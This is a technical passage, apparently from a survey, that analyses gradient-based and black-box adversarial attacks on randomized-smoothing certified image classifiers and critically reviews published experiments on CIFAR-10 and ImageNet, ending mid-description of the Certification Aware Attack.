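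The more serious bias is that the soft average can differ greatly from the vote share, which decides the class. In the earlier example, the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.51 on 60% of the copies and 0.05 on the rest, so cat won the vote with 60% but had an average probability of only 0.33. An attacker who relied on the soft average would wrongly conclude that the input was already misclassified. Multiplying all the logits by a constant β before the softmax can reduce this bias by pushing every probability towards 0 or 1. With β = 100, the 0.51 becomes 0.98, the 0.05 becomes practically zero, and the average rises to 0.59, close to the true vote share. Salman and colleagues show that the soft average approaches the hard vote as β grows, and *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) treats β as an adjustable setting of the soft classifier for the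 same reason.

A large β has a cost, though. Suppose that F rises from 0 to 1 along a straight ramp of width w across the flat boundary and is constant everywhere else. Only copies that land on the ramp have a gradient, and the attacker needs about

σ / (w · φ(t))

copies, on average, for one of them to land there. With σ = 0.5 and w = 0.05, that is 25 copies at the boundary and about 2,300 at t = 3. A ramp of this width has a slope of 20. If the base classifier were ten times as steep, the ramp would be a tenth as wide and the attacker would need ten times as many copies. Raising β narrows the ramp in the same way, and in the limit it turns back into the cliff.

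Levine and colleagues give an extreme example in which one component of the gradient is 2N on one copy in 2N and zero on the others. Its average is exactly 1, but more often than not a sample of N copies contains only zeros. They conclude that the number of copies must grow at least in proportion to the steepest slope of the base classifier, which nobody can usefully bound for an ordinary network. This rules out relying on the sampled gradient for a certificate, but an attacker needs no guarantee and can check whether the attack worked.

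An attacker on a flat part of the loss surface could also lower β. This widens the ramp, so more copies contribute to the gradient, but it moves the soft average further from the vote. Salman and colleagues suggest varying β to improve attacks, but leave open whether it helps.

*Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness* (2020) makes the same substitution for a different purpose. It averages probabilities instead of votes during training, when limited computation allows only a few copies per image. With ten copies, a class's share of the votes can take only eleven values, while the average of ten probabilities reflects any small change.

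Backpropagation also has to store the intermediate values of every layer until the backward pass has used them, so memory use grows with the number of copies processed together. An attacker can keep memory use constant by processing the copies in small batches and adding up their gradients, but running time still grows in proportion to n.

### The Gumbel-softmax substitute

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, attack smoothed classifiers whose last layer outputs a hard label. They replace that layer with a Gumbel-softmax:

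y_k = exp((log π_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ)

Here π_k is the network's probability for class k, each g_k is a fresh random draw from the Gumbel distribution, and τ > 0 is the temperature. Adding g_k to each log π_k and picking the class with the largest sum selects class k with probability exactly π_k. The formula is a differentiable approximation to that random pick, and it gets closer as τ goes to zero.

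At a low temperature, each copy's output looks like a vote, with one class near 1 and the rest near 0, but the average of these outputs is not the vote share. The substitute picks a class with probability 0.51 only 51% of the time, whereas a hard vote would pick it every time. In the cat-and-dog example, the average for cat therefore tends to 0.33 as τ goes to zero. This equals the soft average, so the substitute has the same bias.

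Higher temperatures add a second bias, towards an even split. With two classes and τ = 1, a probability of 0.9 comes out as 0.82 on average. Lowering τ removes that bias but steepens the ramp, so the gradients vary more from copy to copy. Memory use is the same as for the soft average, but the Gumbel noise adds sampling error that the soft average doesn't have.

The soft average therefore looks like the better choice for an attacker with access to the softmax outputs. Cullen and colleagues made the substitution for another reason, which was to measure their attack without mixing in the effect of a more elaborate way around the hard layer. They stress that the attack also works directly on softmax outputs. An attacker can also get around a hard layer by attacking a substitute network and transferring the result, or by estimating the gradient from the outputs alone.

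### Estimating the gradient from votes alone

Stein's lemma makes that last option possible for a hard vote, because it expresses the gradient as an average of noise vectors and needs only the copies' labels. With n copies, that average becomes what statisticians call a score-function estimate:

ĝ = (1/(nσ²)) Σᵢ εᵢ (vᵢ − b)

where vᵢ is 1 if copy i votes for c and 0 otherwise, and b is any constant. Subtracting b does not change the average, because the noise itself averages to zero, but it can greatly reduce the scatter.

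This estimate of the hard vote's gradient is unbiased, and it saves time and memory because it needs no backward pass. Salman and colleagues list these advantages but report that the attack is weak in practice. They suspect that the estimate is too noisy, and a short calculation supports this.

Set b equal to p, the mean vote, and write Z for ε/σ. One copy contributes the vector Z(v − p)/σ. The signal is the average of these vectors, which for a flat boundary has length φ(t)/σ. To find the noise, note that ‖Z‖² is close to d and that (v − p)² averages p(1 − p). Averaging over n copies therefore leaves an error of squared length

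d · p(1 − p) / (n σ²)

Setting this equal to the squared signal φ(t)²/σ² cancels σ and gives

n ≈ d · p(1 − p) / φ(t)²

At the boundary, p = ½ and φ(0)² = 1/(2π), so n is (π/2)d, or about 1.57d. That is some 4,800 copies for CIFAR-10 and 236,000 for ImageNet. Further away, the requirement grows quickly:

| t | p | Chance that 100 votes are unanimous for A | n for signal to equal noise | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
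|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | almost 0 | 1.57d | 4,800 | 236,000 |
| 1 | 0.841 | almost 0 | 2.28d | 7,000 | 343,000 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 10% | 7.6d | 23,000 | 1.1 million |
| 3 | 0.9987 | 87% | 69d | 211,000 | 10 million |
| 4 | 0.99997 | 99.7% | 1,770d | 5.4 million | 266 million |

When signal equals noise, the estimate is about 45 degrees from the true gradient, a cosine of 0.71. An attack can work with a much smaller cosine. But 100 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture at the boundary give a cosine of only about 0.02, so a step of 0.05 moves the image about 0.001 along the true gradient.

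The choice of the baseline b strongly affects the squared error. Mohapatra and colleagues subtract ½, which is ideal at the boundary but at t = 3 gives 185 times the squared error of subtracting the mean vote. The version that Salman and colleagues describe subtracts nothing, which gives twice the squared error of the mean vote at the boundary and about 740 times at t = 3. Matching signal to noise on CIFAR-10 at t = 3 would then take more than 150 million copies, and their attacks used at most 128. Their weak results are therefore little evidence of how well the method would do with a good baseline, though at ImageNet size even the best baseline would require a very large number of copies.

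Certification needs a far more precise gradient than an attack does. According to Mohapatra and colleagues, a useful high-confidence estimate of the whole gradient vector takes 10 billion copies for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet. These figures are compatible with the table because the number of copies grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so reducing the error from 100% to 1% takes 10,000 times as many copies.

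An attacker needs far fewer copies to estimate the gradient's length than its direction, and so can learn that the loss surface is steep without learning which way it rises. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate the length by splitting the copies into two halves, computing an average vector from each, and taking the dot product of the two averages. The errors in the halves are independent and mostly cancel, so the number of copies needed grows only with √d. For an ImageNet picture at the boundary, signal equals noise at about 1,200 copies. Levine and colleagues pair each copy with just one other, which leaves most of the possible pairs unused and makes the number needed proportional to d. Even on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, they saw no significant gain in certified radius below 10 million copies.

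Another estimate pairs each noise vector ε with its mirror image −ε and uses the difference between the two votes. This cancels the mean vote, so the attacker doesn't need to know it. *Revisiting Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Lin and Deng, 2025) uses paired differences for the general problem of minimising a function from its values alone, and explains that pairing makes the variance depend much less on dimension. (That optimisation technique is also called "randomised smoothing".) But the paper's theory requires a function without jumps, whose values at two nearby points are close together. Two hard votes either agree or differ by a full 1, so much of the benefit disappears. Even for functions without jumps, the best guarantee the paper proves requires a number of samples that grows as d^(3/2).

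### Why backpropagation avoids most of this price

A score-function estimate multiplies the classifier's yes-or-no answer on each noisy copy of the input by the noise vector added to that copy. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, that vector has a length of about 194, but its component along the direction to the boundary is only about 0.5. The rest is irrelevant and has to average out over many copies.

Backpropagation instead returns the slope of F in all 150,528 directions from a single copy. In the ramp example, every copy that lands on the ramp has a gradient pointing straight at the boundary, so one such copy is enough to find that direction in any dimension.

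Real networks are less tidy, because the gradients of different copies point in different directions. For any base classifier with a differentiable F, signal equals noise at

n = E‖∇F‖² / ‖E[∇F]‖² − 1

If the gradients have similar lengths and the typical cosine between two of them is 0.05, this comes to about 19 copies. The formula does not include dimension, so more pixels do not by themselves require more copies, though larger images may need more if their gradients are less aligned.

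The attacker still needs many noisy copies where the surface is flat. If nearly every copy is far from the ramp, the few that reach it dominate the average, and the estimate changes a lot from one set of copies to the next. At t = 3, backpropagation removes the factor d from the number of copies needed, but not the factor that comes from φ(3) being small.

### The order of logarithm and mean

SmoothAdv averages the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm. An attack that uses EOT with the usual cross-entropy loss takes the logarithm for each copy and then averages:

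SmoothAdv: −log( (1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢ )

EOT: (1/n) Σᵢ ( −log Fᵢ )

Suppose there are two copies, with F = 0.9 and F = 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, so the SmoothAdv loss is 0.69. The separate losses are 0.11 and 2.30, so the EOT loss, their average, is 1.20. SmoothAdv gives both copies' probability gradients equal weight, whereas EOT divides each gradient by that copy's probability, so the copy the network gets wrong has nine times the weight of the one it gets right.

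The difference is easier to see in terms of logits. With two classes, the gradient of F is F(1 − F) times the gradient of the logit margin, the correct class's logit minus the other one. Leaving out factors common to all copies, the weights on the margin gradients are as follows:

| Probability of the correct class on one copy | Weight in SmoothAdv, F(1 − F) | Weight in EOT, 1 − F |
|---|---|---|
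| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The SmoothAdv gradient gives most weight to copies near the decision boundary, where a small perturbation can change the vote. EOT gives most of its weight to copies that are already misclassified, and pushing those further doesn't help the attacker change the vote. If the second copy's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the EOT loss rises from 1.20 to 3.51, but the average probability falls only from 0.50 to 0.45 and the vote stays the same.

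According to Salman and colleagues, maximising the EOT loss finds an adversarial example of the base classifier that survives Gaussian noise, whereas their own objective attacks the smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues had used the EOT loss in their attack and also to justify training on noisy images, where it is appropriate. By Jensen's inequality, the EOT loss, which averages the losses on separate noisy images, is never smaller than the loss of the average prediction. Training lowers this upper bound and so limits the loss of the average prediction, but an attacker who raises the bound may not raise that loss.

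The table also shows that the order hardly matters while every copy still has a high probability of being correct. The two sets of weights are then almost equal, so both attacks start in nearly the same direction. The directions diverge once some copies have crossed the decision boundary. With a single copy the two formulas are identical, and Salman and colleagues used only one per step when they trained their ImageNet models. EOT also gives exactly SmoothAdv's direction if the attacker drops the logarithm from the loss and averages the gradients of the probabilities themselves.

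Cullen and colleagues also target averages, and criticise EOT as inefficient because it attacks each noisy draw separately. Their attack reduces the gap between the average scores of the top two classes. This moves the input in the same direction as SmoothAdv when there are two classes, but may not when there are a thousand, because lowering the correct class's score may spread its votes over many rivals without any of them overtaking it. The gap objective also raises the runner-up's score.

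### Fixed and fresh noise

Salman and colleagues draw the noise once and reuse it at every step, expecting this to stabilise the attack. Cohen and colleagues draw new noise at each step. The two attacks also have different objectives, so comparing their success rates alone can't show which difference matters.

With fixed noise, the loss surface stays the same throughout the attack because the loss is always computed on the same n noisy copies. Its gradient can be computed exactly, progress is easy to monitor, and the attack can converge to a maximum. However, that maximum may be specific to those copies. With n = 1, the attack finds an ordinary adversarial example for one noisy image, which may have no effect on the vote over fresh noise. Checking whether the attack succeeded therefore requires a new noise sample.

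If the attacker draws fresh noise at each step, the errors in the gradient estimates are independent and partly cancel. If each estimate has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient, the true gradient stays constant, and the attack takes 100 steps of length η, then the image moves 10η in the right direction with either fresh or fixed noise. With fresh noise, the sideways errors add up like a random walk to about 10η, and the image ends up about 14η from where it started. With fixed noise, if the error is the same at every step, the sideways movement is about 99η and the total distance is about 100η. The attack with fixed noise therefore uses about seven times as much of the permitted perturbation norm for the same progress.

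Fresh noise also helps on plateaus. At t = 3, a sample of 100 copies contains at least one vote against A only 13% of the time. An attacker who keeps that sample for 20 steps starts with a 13% chance of learning anything, while one who draws 20 samples has a 93% chance. Both run the network 2,000 times. (As the fixed-noise attack moves the image, a vote may change by luck, but with no gradient to follow it is unlikely to be moving the right way.)

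The advantage reverses for an attacker who estimates slopes by comparing outputs at two nearby points. Suppose the points are μ = 0.05 apart in a random direction and each gets its own 600 noisy copies. At the boundary, the difference between the two vote shares has a sampling error of about 0.03, and dividing by μ turns this into an error of 0.58 in the slope. The true slope in a typical random direction on ImageNet is about 0.002. Using the same noise at both points removes that error, but the plateaus return because the move changes any of the 600 votes only about 6% of the time.

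Only a white-box attacker can choose between these problems, because it generates the noise itself, whereas the defender draws new noise for each black-box query. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) analyses a related randomised objective, in which each query is evaluated on one of two nearly identical functions, f and f̃, chosen at random. If the two points used to estimate the slope are evaluated on different functions, the estimate contains an extra term of size |f(x) − f̃(x)|/μ. This term averages to zero, but it can be large when μ is small, even if the functions differ very little.

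### Normalised steps

PGD divides the gradient by its length, so even the slope of 0.009 at t = 3 produces a full step. If the direction is right, that step is as useful as one taken where the slope is steep. The attacks of Cohen and colleagues and of Cullen and colleagues both normalise the gradient at each step.

Dividing by the norm also scales an inaccurate gradient estimate up to a full-length step. Suppose a score-function attack on an ImageNet picture at t = 3 draws a sample of noisy copies with one vote against A. After the mean vote is subtracted, the estimated gradient lies almost exactly along the noise vector of the copy that produced that vote. This vector extends about 3.3σ towards the boundary, because the copy crossed it, but its total length is about 388σ, so the cosine is 0.008. Twenty normalised steps of 0.05 in that direction move the image 1.0 in total but bring it less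 than 0.01 closer to a boundary 1.5 away. A large final norm therefore doesn't show that the attack has properly tested the direction towards the boundary. If the vote is unanimous and the attacker subtracts the observed vote share, the estimate is exactly zero, and normalising it means dividing zero by zero unless the code skips the step.

Taking more steps helps an attack only if their total length grows. Salman and colleagues set the step length to 2ε/T, where T is the number of steps and ε the permitted norm, so with normalised gradients the total length is always 2ε. If each step has a cosine of c with the true gradient, the attack moves about 2εc towards a flat boundary, whatever T is. With ε = 3 and a boundary 1.5 away, it reaches the boundary only if c is at least 0.25. An attacker with a poorer gradient estimate has to use more copies per step, or longer steps with fresh noise.

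## Controlled experiments: attacks on smoothed classifiers

In theory, backpropagation through a few dozen noisy copies of an input should give an attacker a usable gradient, except where nearly every copy gets the same label. Experiments since 2019 are broadly consistent with this. Gradient attacks find adversarial examples for smoothed classifiers, even on ImageNet, and sometimes not far outside the certified radius. When an attack fails on an image, the reason is much harder to determine.

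### Searching just outside the certified radius

Cohen and colleagues tested how tight their certificates were by attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a ResNet-50 base and σ = 0.25. For each image that the model classified correctly with a certified radius R, they searched for an adversarial example within 1.5R and within 2R. The attack took 20 normalised gradient steps of length 0.1 on the EOT loss, with 1,000 new noise samples at each step. It succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5R and 53% at 2R.

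For about half of the images on which the attack succeeded, the nearest adversarial example is less than twice as far away as the certificate guarantees. The ratio was about twenty in the ball example from the theory, so real decision regions look much less extreme, at least where the attack succeeded.

The failed attacks are harder to interpret, partly because of the formula for R. Cohen and colleagues certified with the shortcut σΦ⁻¹(pA), which can be very pessimistic when the remaining votes are spread over a thousand classes. If the true class gets 60% of the votes and no other class gets more than 5%, the shortcut gives a radius of 0.25σ, while the full formula gives 0.95σ. No adversarial example then exists within 2R, or 0.5σ, so even a perfect attack would have counted as a failure.

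The attack was also weaker than it could have been. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the loss they maximised is not an attacker's real objective, and that effective attacks on smoothing were outside the scope of their paper. The limit on the distance the attack could travel was probably a minor problem. Twenty steps of 0.1 add up to 2.0, and with 100,000 copies the largest possible value of 2R is about 1.96, so only images with the very largest radii required an almost straight path.

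The two percentages can't be converted into accuracy at a fixed attack size, because the permitted norm scales with R. For an image with R = 0.05, the attack can have a norm of up to 0.1, and for one with R = 0.9, up to 1.8. The test therefore measures how loose the certificates are, but provides little information about how many images would withstand an attack of norm 1.

### How many noise samples an attack needs

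Salman and colleagues varied the number of noise samples used in the attack. They attacked the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, which use a 110-layer ResNet as the base classifier and noise levels σ of 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Their attack, SmoothAdv, increases the loss of the averaged probability. It took 20 steps, each a tenth of the permitted norm, and used between 1 and 128 noisy copies of the input per step. The smoothed classifier then voted over 100,000 fresh noisy copies, and abstentions counted as errors.

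With one noisy copy of the image, SmoothAdv did worse than ordinary PGD on the base classifier, which ignores the noise. An attack that keeps reusing a single copy is optimised to fool only that copy. Ordinary PGD also follows one gradient per step, but it takes that gradient from the clean image, at the centre of the noisy copies, and the resulting direction probably carries over better to the rest of them. As the number of copies grew, SmoothAdv overtook ordinary PGD, and Salman and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement beyond 128 copies.

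At that point a gap remained between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Salman and colleagues show it only as curves, but another of their results limits its size. They also trained their own classifiers on SmoothAdv examples, and report that the certified accuracies of these new classifiers were higher than the accuracies of the original ones under attack. The original classifiers' accuracy under attack must therefore lie between the two certified accuracies:

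| ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy, original classifiers | Certified accuracy, SmoothAdv-trained classifiers | Largest possible gap for the original classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 15 points |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 16 points |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% | 16 points |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 11 points |

At radius 1.0, for instance, the attack left between 22% and 38% of the images correctly classified. Each figure is the best result across the four noise levels at that radius, chosen separately for certification and for attack, so the gap for any one classifier could be larger.

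The plateau at 128 copies could also occur if the remaining images lay on very flat parts of the surface, so I would not conclude from it that the gradient was accurate by then and that the rest of the gap comes from loose certificates. In the ramp example, an image three standard deviations from the boundary needed about 2,300 copies before one carried any gradient, so going from 128 to 256 would change almost nothing.

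 The experiment rules out a shortage of samples as the explanation only for images where a moderate increase would have helped.

When Salman and colleagues let the classifier vote over more noisy copies of each input, its accuracy under attack rose because it abstained less often. Some of an attack's apparent success against a classifier that uses few copies therefore comes from abstentions on close votes.

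Adversarial training indirectly tests the gradients. Salman and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on SmoothAdv examples made with one noise sample and one or two steps. Certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples of the base classifier alone helped less, and using more noise samples (up to eight) tended to help more. These gains can't be an artefact of a weak attack, because a certificate doesn't depend on any attack. The SmoothAdv gradient must point towards real weaknesses often enough to make training on it useful, even if it misses many of them on a given image.

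### When averaging gradients is worth the cost

An attacker with a fixed amount of computation can average many gradients at each step or take more steps with one gradient each. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,000 ImageNet images in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022). They attacked the noise-trained ResNet-50 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, which classified each image by a vote over 500 noisy copies. The attack was targeted, so it had to produce one particular wrong class, and it could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

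At σ = 0.25, PGD with a single noise sample per step did well if it ran for enough steps. At σ = 0.5, averaging over several samples began to help. With 1,000 gradient computations in total, 100 steps of 10 samples each succeeded on 40.3% of images, while 1,000 steps of one sample succeeded on 34.8%. The difference of 5.5 points isn't large, but with 1,000 images it is probably not due to chance.

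Gao and colleagues also revisited five older randomised defences that other researchers had broken with EOT. PGD without EOT still succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. Against one defence, which rescales images at random, 200 gradient computations were as effective as 30,000. They argue that these defences contain little randomness, and that a long run of short steps already averages over it. An attacker therefore doesn't always need EOT against a randomised defence. Gaussian smoothing at σ = 0.5 is one of the few cases where they found that EOT clearly helps.

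The perturbations in this experiment are much larger than those in certification. A change of 8 levels in every pixel value has an ℓ2 norm of about 12, and no certificate at σ = 0.5 with 100,000 copies can exceed 1.9. The attack still failed on most images, but forcing one chosen class out of a thousand is much harder than causing an error of any kind, so we can infer little from the 40.3% about how well an untargeted attack would have done.

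Gao and colleagues also separated the effect of averaging from the effect of training on noise. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they smoothed a ResNet-34 before and after fine-tuning it on noisy images. At noise levels of 0.3 and above, a targeted attack was nearly infeasible before fine-tuning but became much more effective afterwards. However, the network also classified noisy images badly before fine-tuning, and Gao and colleagues attribute its apparent robustness to these errors. A network is hard to steer towards a chosen class if its output under noise hardly depends on the image.

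They support this with a proof that such a defence loses robustness as the classifier learns to ignore the randomness. In their model, a majority vote over noisy copies is exactly as robust as the undefended classifier. But the model has one dimension and a single threshold, so its boundary is flat, and averaging never moves a flat boundary. The proof therefore doesn't show that smoothing is useless for photographs, where boundaries curve.

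### Gradients that draw the target class

Success rates give only indirect evidence about the gradients. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) examined the images produced when an attack follows the gradients a long way. The experiment used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet pictures and smoothed at σ = 0.5. The targeted attack took 300 steps of length 0.7, with 20 noise samples per step. The perturbation could have a norm of up to 40, which is plainly visible and, if spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about 26 brightness levels.

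Following an ordinary network's gradient added something like grain to the original photograph, while following the smoothed network's gradient produced pictures with recognisable features of the target class. Researchers had already seen this effect, known as perceptually aligned gradients, in networks trained on adversarial examples. With noise of σ = 1.0, the attack on the smoothed network tended to produce one coherent object, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered features of the class around the picture.

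This fits the theory well. Averaging removes structure much finer than σ, and the coarse structure that remains is more likely to correspond to visible parts of objects. The lengths of the perturbations also fit. Three hundred steps of 0.7 in random directions would move an image a distance of only about 12, but the perturbations reached 40. Successive gradients must therefore have agreed far more than they would by chance, so the surface has persistent slopes and its gradients are meaningful.

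This comparison is hard to interpret, though, because the ordinary network had neither noise training nor averaging. Kaur and colleagues found that a single noise sample per step already gave recognisable pictures, only slightly less developed (a terrier had fewer ears), and that using more than 20 samples made little difference. This suggests that much of the effect may come from how the base network was trained. They did not test a noise-trained network without noise at attack time, which would have helped to separate the effects of training and averaging.

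The attack also maximised the average logit of the target class. A logit can keep a useful slope where the softmax probability is practically zero, so gradient ascent is easier on this surface than on the one SmoothAdv uses. When Kaur and colleagues switched to the cross-entropy loss of the averaged probability, the pictures resembled the target class less. A perturbation norm of 40 is also about twenty times the largest radius anyone could certify at this σ with 100,000 noisy copies. Good gradients over that distance don't guarantee good gradients in the nearly flat region around the starting image, where a small attack has to work.

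Kaur and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and did not determine what caused the effect. Classifiers that Salman and colleagues trained on SmoothAdv examples produced pictures of similar quality, even though their certified robustness is much better. So the appearance of the gradients is at best a rough guide to robustness.

### Attackers who see only the label

In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) treated smoothing as a practical defence against black-box attackers. They ran three attacks, HSJA, SurFree and RayS, on 200 ImageNet images with up to 2,000 queries each. These attacks use only the returned label to search for the smallest perturbation that changes it. The targets were an ordinary ResNet-50 smoothed at σ = 0.05 and 0.15, and a noise-trained version smoothed at 0.25.

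The perturbations that the attacks found were at least 30 times as large as the certified radii. The best defence used settings that are bad for certification, since certifying a large radius requires a large σ and many noisy copies of the input. The attacks were less effective when the classifier voted over few copies, and raising σ reduced accuracy without adding much robustness. The noise-trained network at σ = 0.25 was no more robust than the ordinary one at σ = 0.15, and against RayS it did worse than a ResNet-50 without smoothing.

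Fewer copies helped because they disrupt the binary search that all three attacks use. The search moves along a line between a correctly classified image and a misclassified one to find the point where the label changes. With few copies, the vote near the boundary is close to a coin toss, so the search often stops in the wrong place. HSJA then estimates the boundary's direction by querying noisy versions of that point. If the point is too far from the boundary, every query returns the same label and HSJA cannot estimate the direction. Maho and colleagues report that HSJA sometimes crashed for this reason. RayS uses the search only to refine its result, and was less affected.

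This is a real obstacle for an attacker with 2,000 queries, but it doesn't mean the boundary is far away. The boundary of the exact smoothed classifier depends on σ and the base network, not on the number of copies in each vote. An attacker who repeats queries can average out the random variation between votes, and one who has the weights can choose the number of copies. The apparent contradiction with Salman and colleagues, who found that accuracy under attack rose with more copies, arises because their attacker never queried the defender's vote while searching, so extra copies only reduced abstentions.

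The factor of 30 doesn't measure how loose certificates are, either. With access to the gradient, Cohen and colleagues broke about half of their images within twice the certified radius. Maho and colleagues attacked a very similar target at σ = 0.25, a noise-trained ResNet-50, so most of the difference for that network probably comes from the attacks. For the ordinary network, the small σ also contributes, since no certificate based on 100,000 copies can exceed about 0.19 at σ = 0.05.

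### Wrong answers with large certificates

Some attacks search for an altered image that the smoothed classifier misclassifies and also certifies at a large radius. This misleads users who take a large radius as a sign that the label is trustworthy.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the first of these, the Shadow Attack. It penalises perturbations that are rough, that shift the overall colour balance, or that differ between the red, green and blue channels. It does not limit the ℓ2 norm, so the resulting changes can be large but are smooth, resembling shadows. The attack took 300 gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and 400 noise samples. To save computation, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the possible target classes for each ImageNet image.

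The version with separate colour channels always found an adversarial example for images on which the classifier did not abstain. The average certified radii were:

| Data set | σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
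| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that their adversarial images get larger radii on average than natural ones. This is true on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it is true only at σ = 0.25, and only by a small margin. At the two higher noise levels, the false certificates were about 40% smaller than the real ones. Trying more than ten target classes might have narrowed the difference.

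The Shadow Attack averages the cross-entropy over the noisy copies, so it takes the logarithm before the mean, as EOT does. This order is a poor choice for untargeted attacks, but it suits targeted ones because the copies not yet classified as the target get the most weight. The attack therefore keeps working on the last few of these copies, which limit the certified radius.

The more recent attack is GhostCert (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025, *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*). It limits the norm of the change to 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 and changes only the parts of the image most important to the classification. A segmentation model divides the image into regions, and the attack keeps the five that best overlap a heat map of the classifier's attention. Vo and colleagues tested the attack on 100 correctly classified ImageNet images per setting, against three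 defences: a single smoothed ResNet-50, a smoothed ensemble of three ResNet-50s, and DensePure, which puts a diffusion denoiser in front of a large transformer.

Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert's untargeted attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. Its targeted attacks, which had to produce a certificate for one chosen class, succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with just over 20% for the Shadow Attack. Against DensePure, GhostCert's success rate ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the settings. Higher noise made targeted attacks much harder. In a smaller test of 20 images on the ensemble at σ = 0.5, untargeted success rose from 35% at norm 2 to 90% at norm 10, while targeted success rose only from 0% to 30%.

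The untargeted figures need some care, because Vo and colleagues count any image that the classifier no longer certifies as its original class. Abstentions are therefore successes. They certified with only 1,000 copies, at which a class needs about 55% of the vote, so an image on which the correct class still had 54% would count as broken. Their targeted tests record abstentions separately, and against the single ResNet-50 these were common:

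| Permitted norm | Abstentions at σ = 0.25 | Abstentions at σ = 0.5 | Abstentions at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| 6 | 16% | 52% | 21% |
| 8 | 4% | 38% | 34% |
| 10 | 2% | 45% | 45% |

At σ = 0.5 and norm 2, most attempts ended in abstention because the procedure could not certify any class. At σ = 1.0, abstentions grew with the permitted norm, which suggests that even at norm 10 many images were only just reaching the contested region. An untargeted success rate that counts both abstentions and wrong answers can therefore rise well before the attack produces many wrong answers.

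The printed step rule is also odd, because it rescales the perturbation to the full permitted norm after every step, even if the perturbation was shorter. The first step therefore moves the image the full permitted distance, and later steps can only change the perturbation's direction. The listed step length is 0.0001, so at norm 4 a thousand further steps would change the direction by less than two degrees. Either the code differs from the printed description, or GhostCert is close to a single-step attack. If it is close to a single-step attack, its success would be striking evidence that the first gradient at an ImageNet image can point in a useful direction, and a proper multi-step version should do better.

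Vo and colleagues give two example images, whose originals had certified radii of 0.40 and 0.58. GhostCert made the classifier give both a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.23, using perturbations with norms of 4 and 6, while the Shadow Attack needed norms of about 13. The largest radius certifiable with 1,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5 is 1.23, so at that noise level the classifier must have assigned every copy to the wrong class.

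None of this makes a certificate false. A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same within R of the image the classifier received, and that answer can be wrong. The original image sits in one ball of constant label, and the altered image sits in another ball with a different label. The two balls can't overlap, so

‖δ‖₂ ≥ R(original) + R(altered)

In the first example the two radii add up to 1.63, and the perturbation had a norm of 4. An attack of norm 1 on the same image could not have produced a false certificate larger than 0.60. The formula also implies that if the attacker's norm is at most ε, a defender can still trust a certificate larger than ε to mean that the label is the one the classifier would have given the unaltered image. But perturbations with norms of 4 to 10 can be hard to see on a full-size photograph, and certificates on ImageNet are rarely close to that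 large.

These attacks are relevant to the loss surface because they show that a gradient method can move an ImageNet image across the decision boundary and deep into the wrong class, at least when the permitted norm is several times the certified radius. However, they search for large false certificates rather than the nearest adversarial example. The Certification Aware Attack of Cullen and colleagues does search for the nearest example, and its success on ImageNet is very uneven.

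## A case study: uneven attack success on ImageNet

Cullen and colleagues designed the Certification Aware Attack to find adversarial examples as close as possible to the certified radius. It succeeded on at least 90% of small images, but on only 63% of ImageNet photographs at σ = 0.5 and 52% at σ = 1.0. PGD, the method it was meant to improve on, succeeded on 82% and 91% of the photographs respectively. In an earlier version of the same work, PGD's success rates were only 59% and 46%. Such large differences between two versions of one experiment suggest that the success rate depended on the attack settings as well as the loss surface.

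Cullen, Montague and colleagues first described the attack in *The Certification Paradox*, a February 2023 preprint. The final version appeared in July 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, with the same attack and new results. In both versions, they argue that publishing certificates helps attackers.

### Steps sized from the certificate

No adversarial example exists inside a certified radius, so an attacker who knows the radius doesn't need to search there. The Certification Aware Attack uses this to choose its step lengths. At each point, it follows the normalised gradient of the gap between the top two classes. A binary search finds where a straight line in that direction leaves every ball certified so far for the original class. The attack multiplies the distance to that point by 1 + δ, with δ between 0.01 and 0.1, so that the step ends slightly beyond it. It also keeps the step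 length between ε_min and ε_max.

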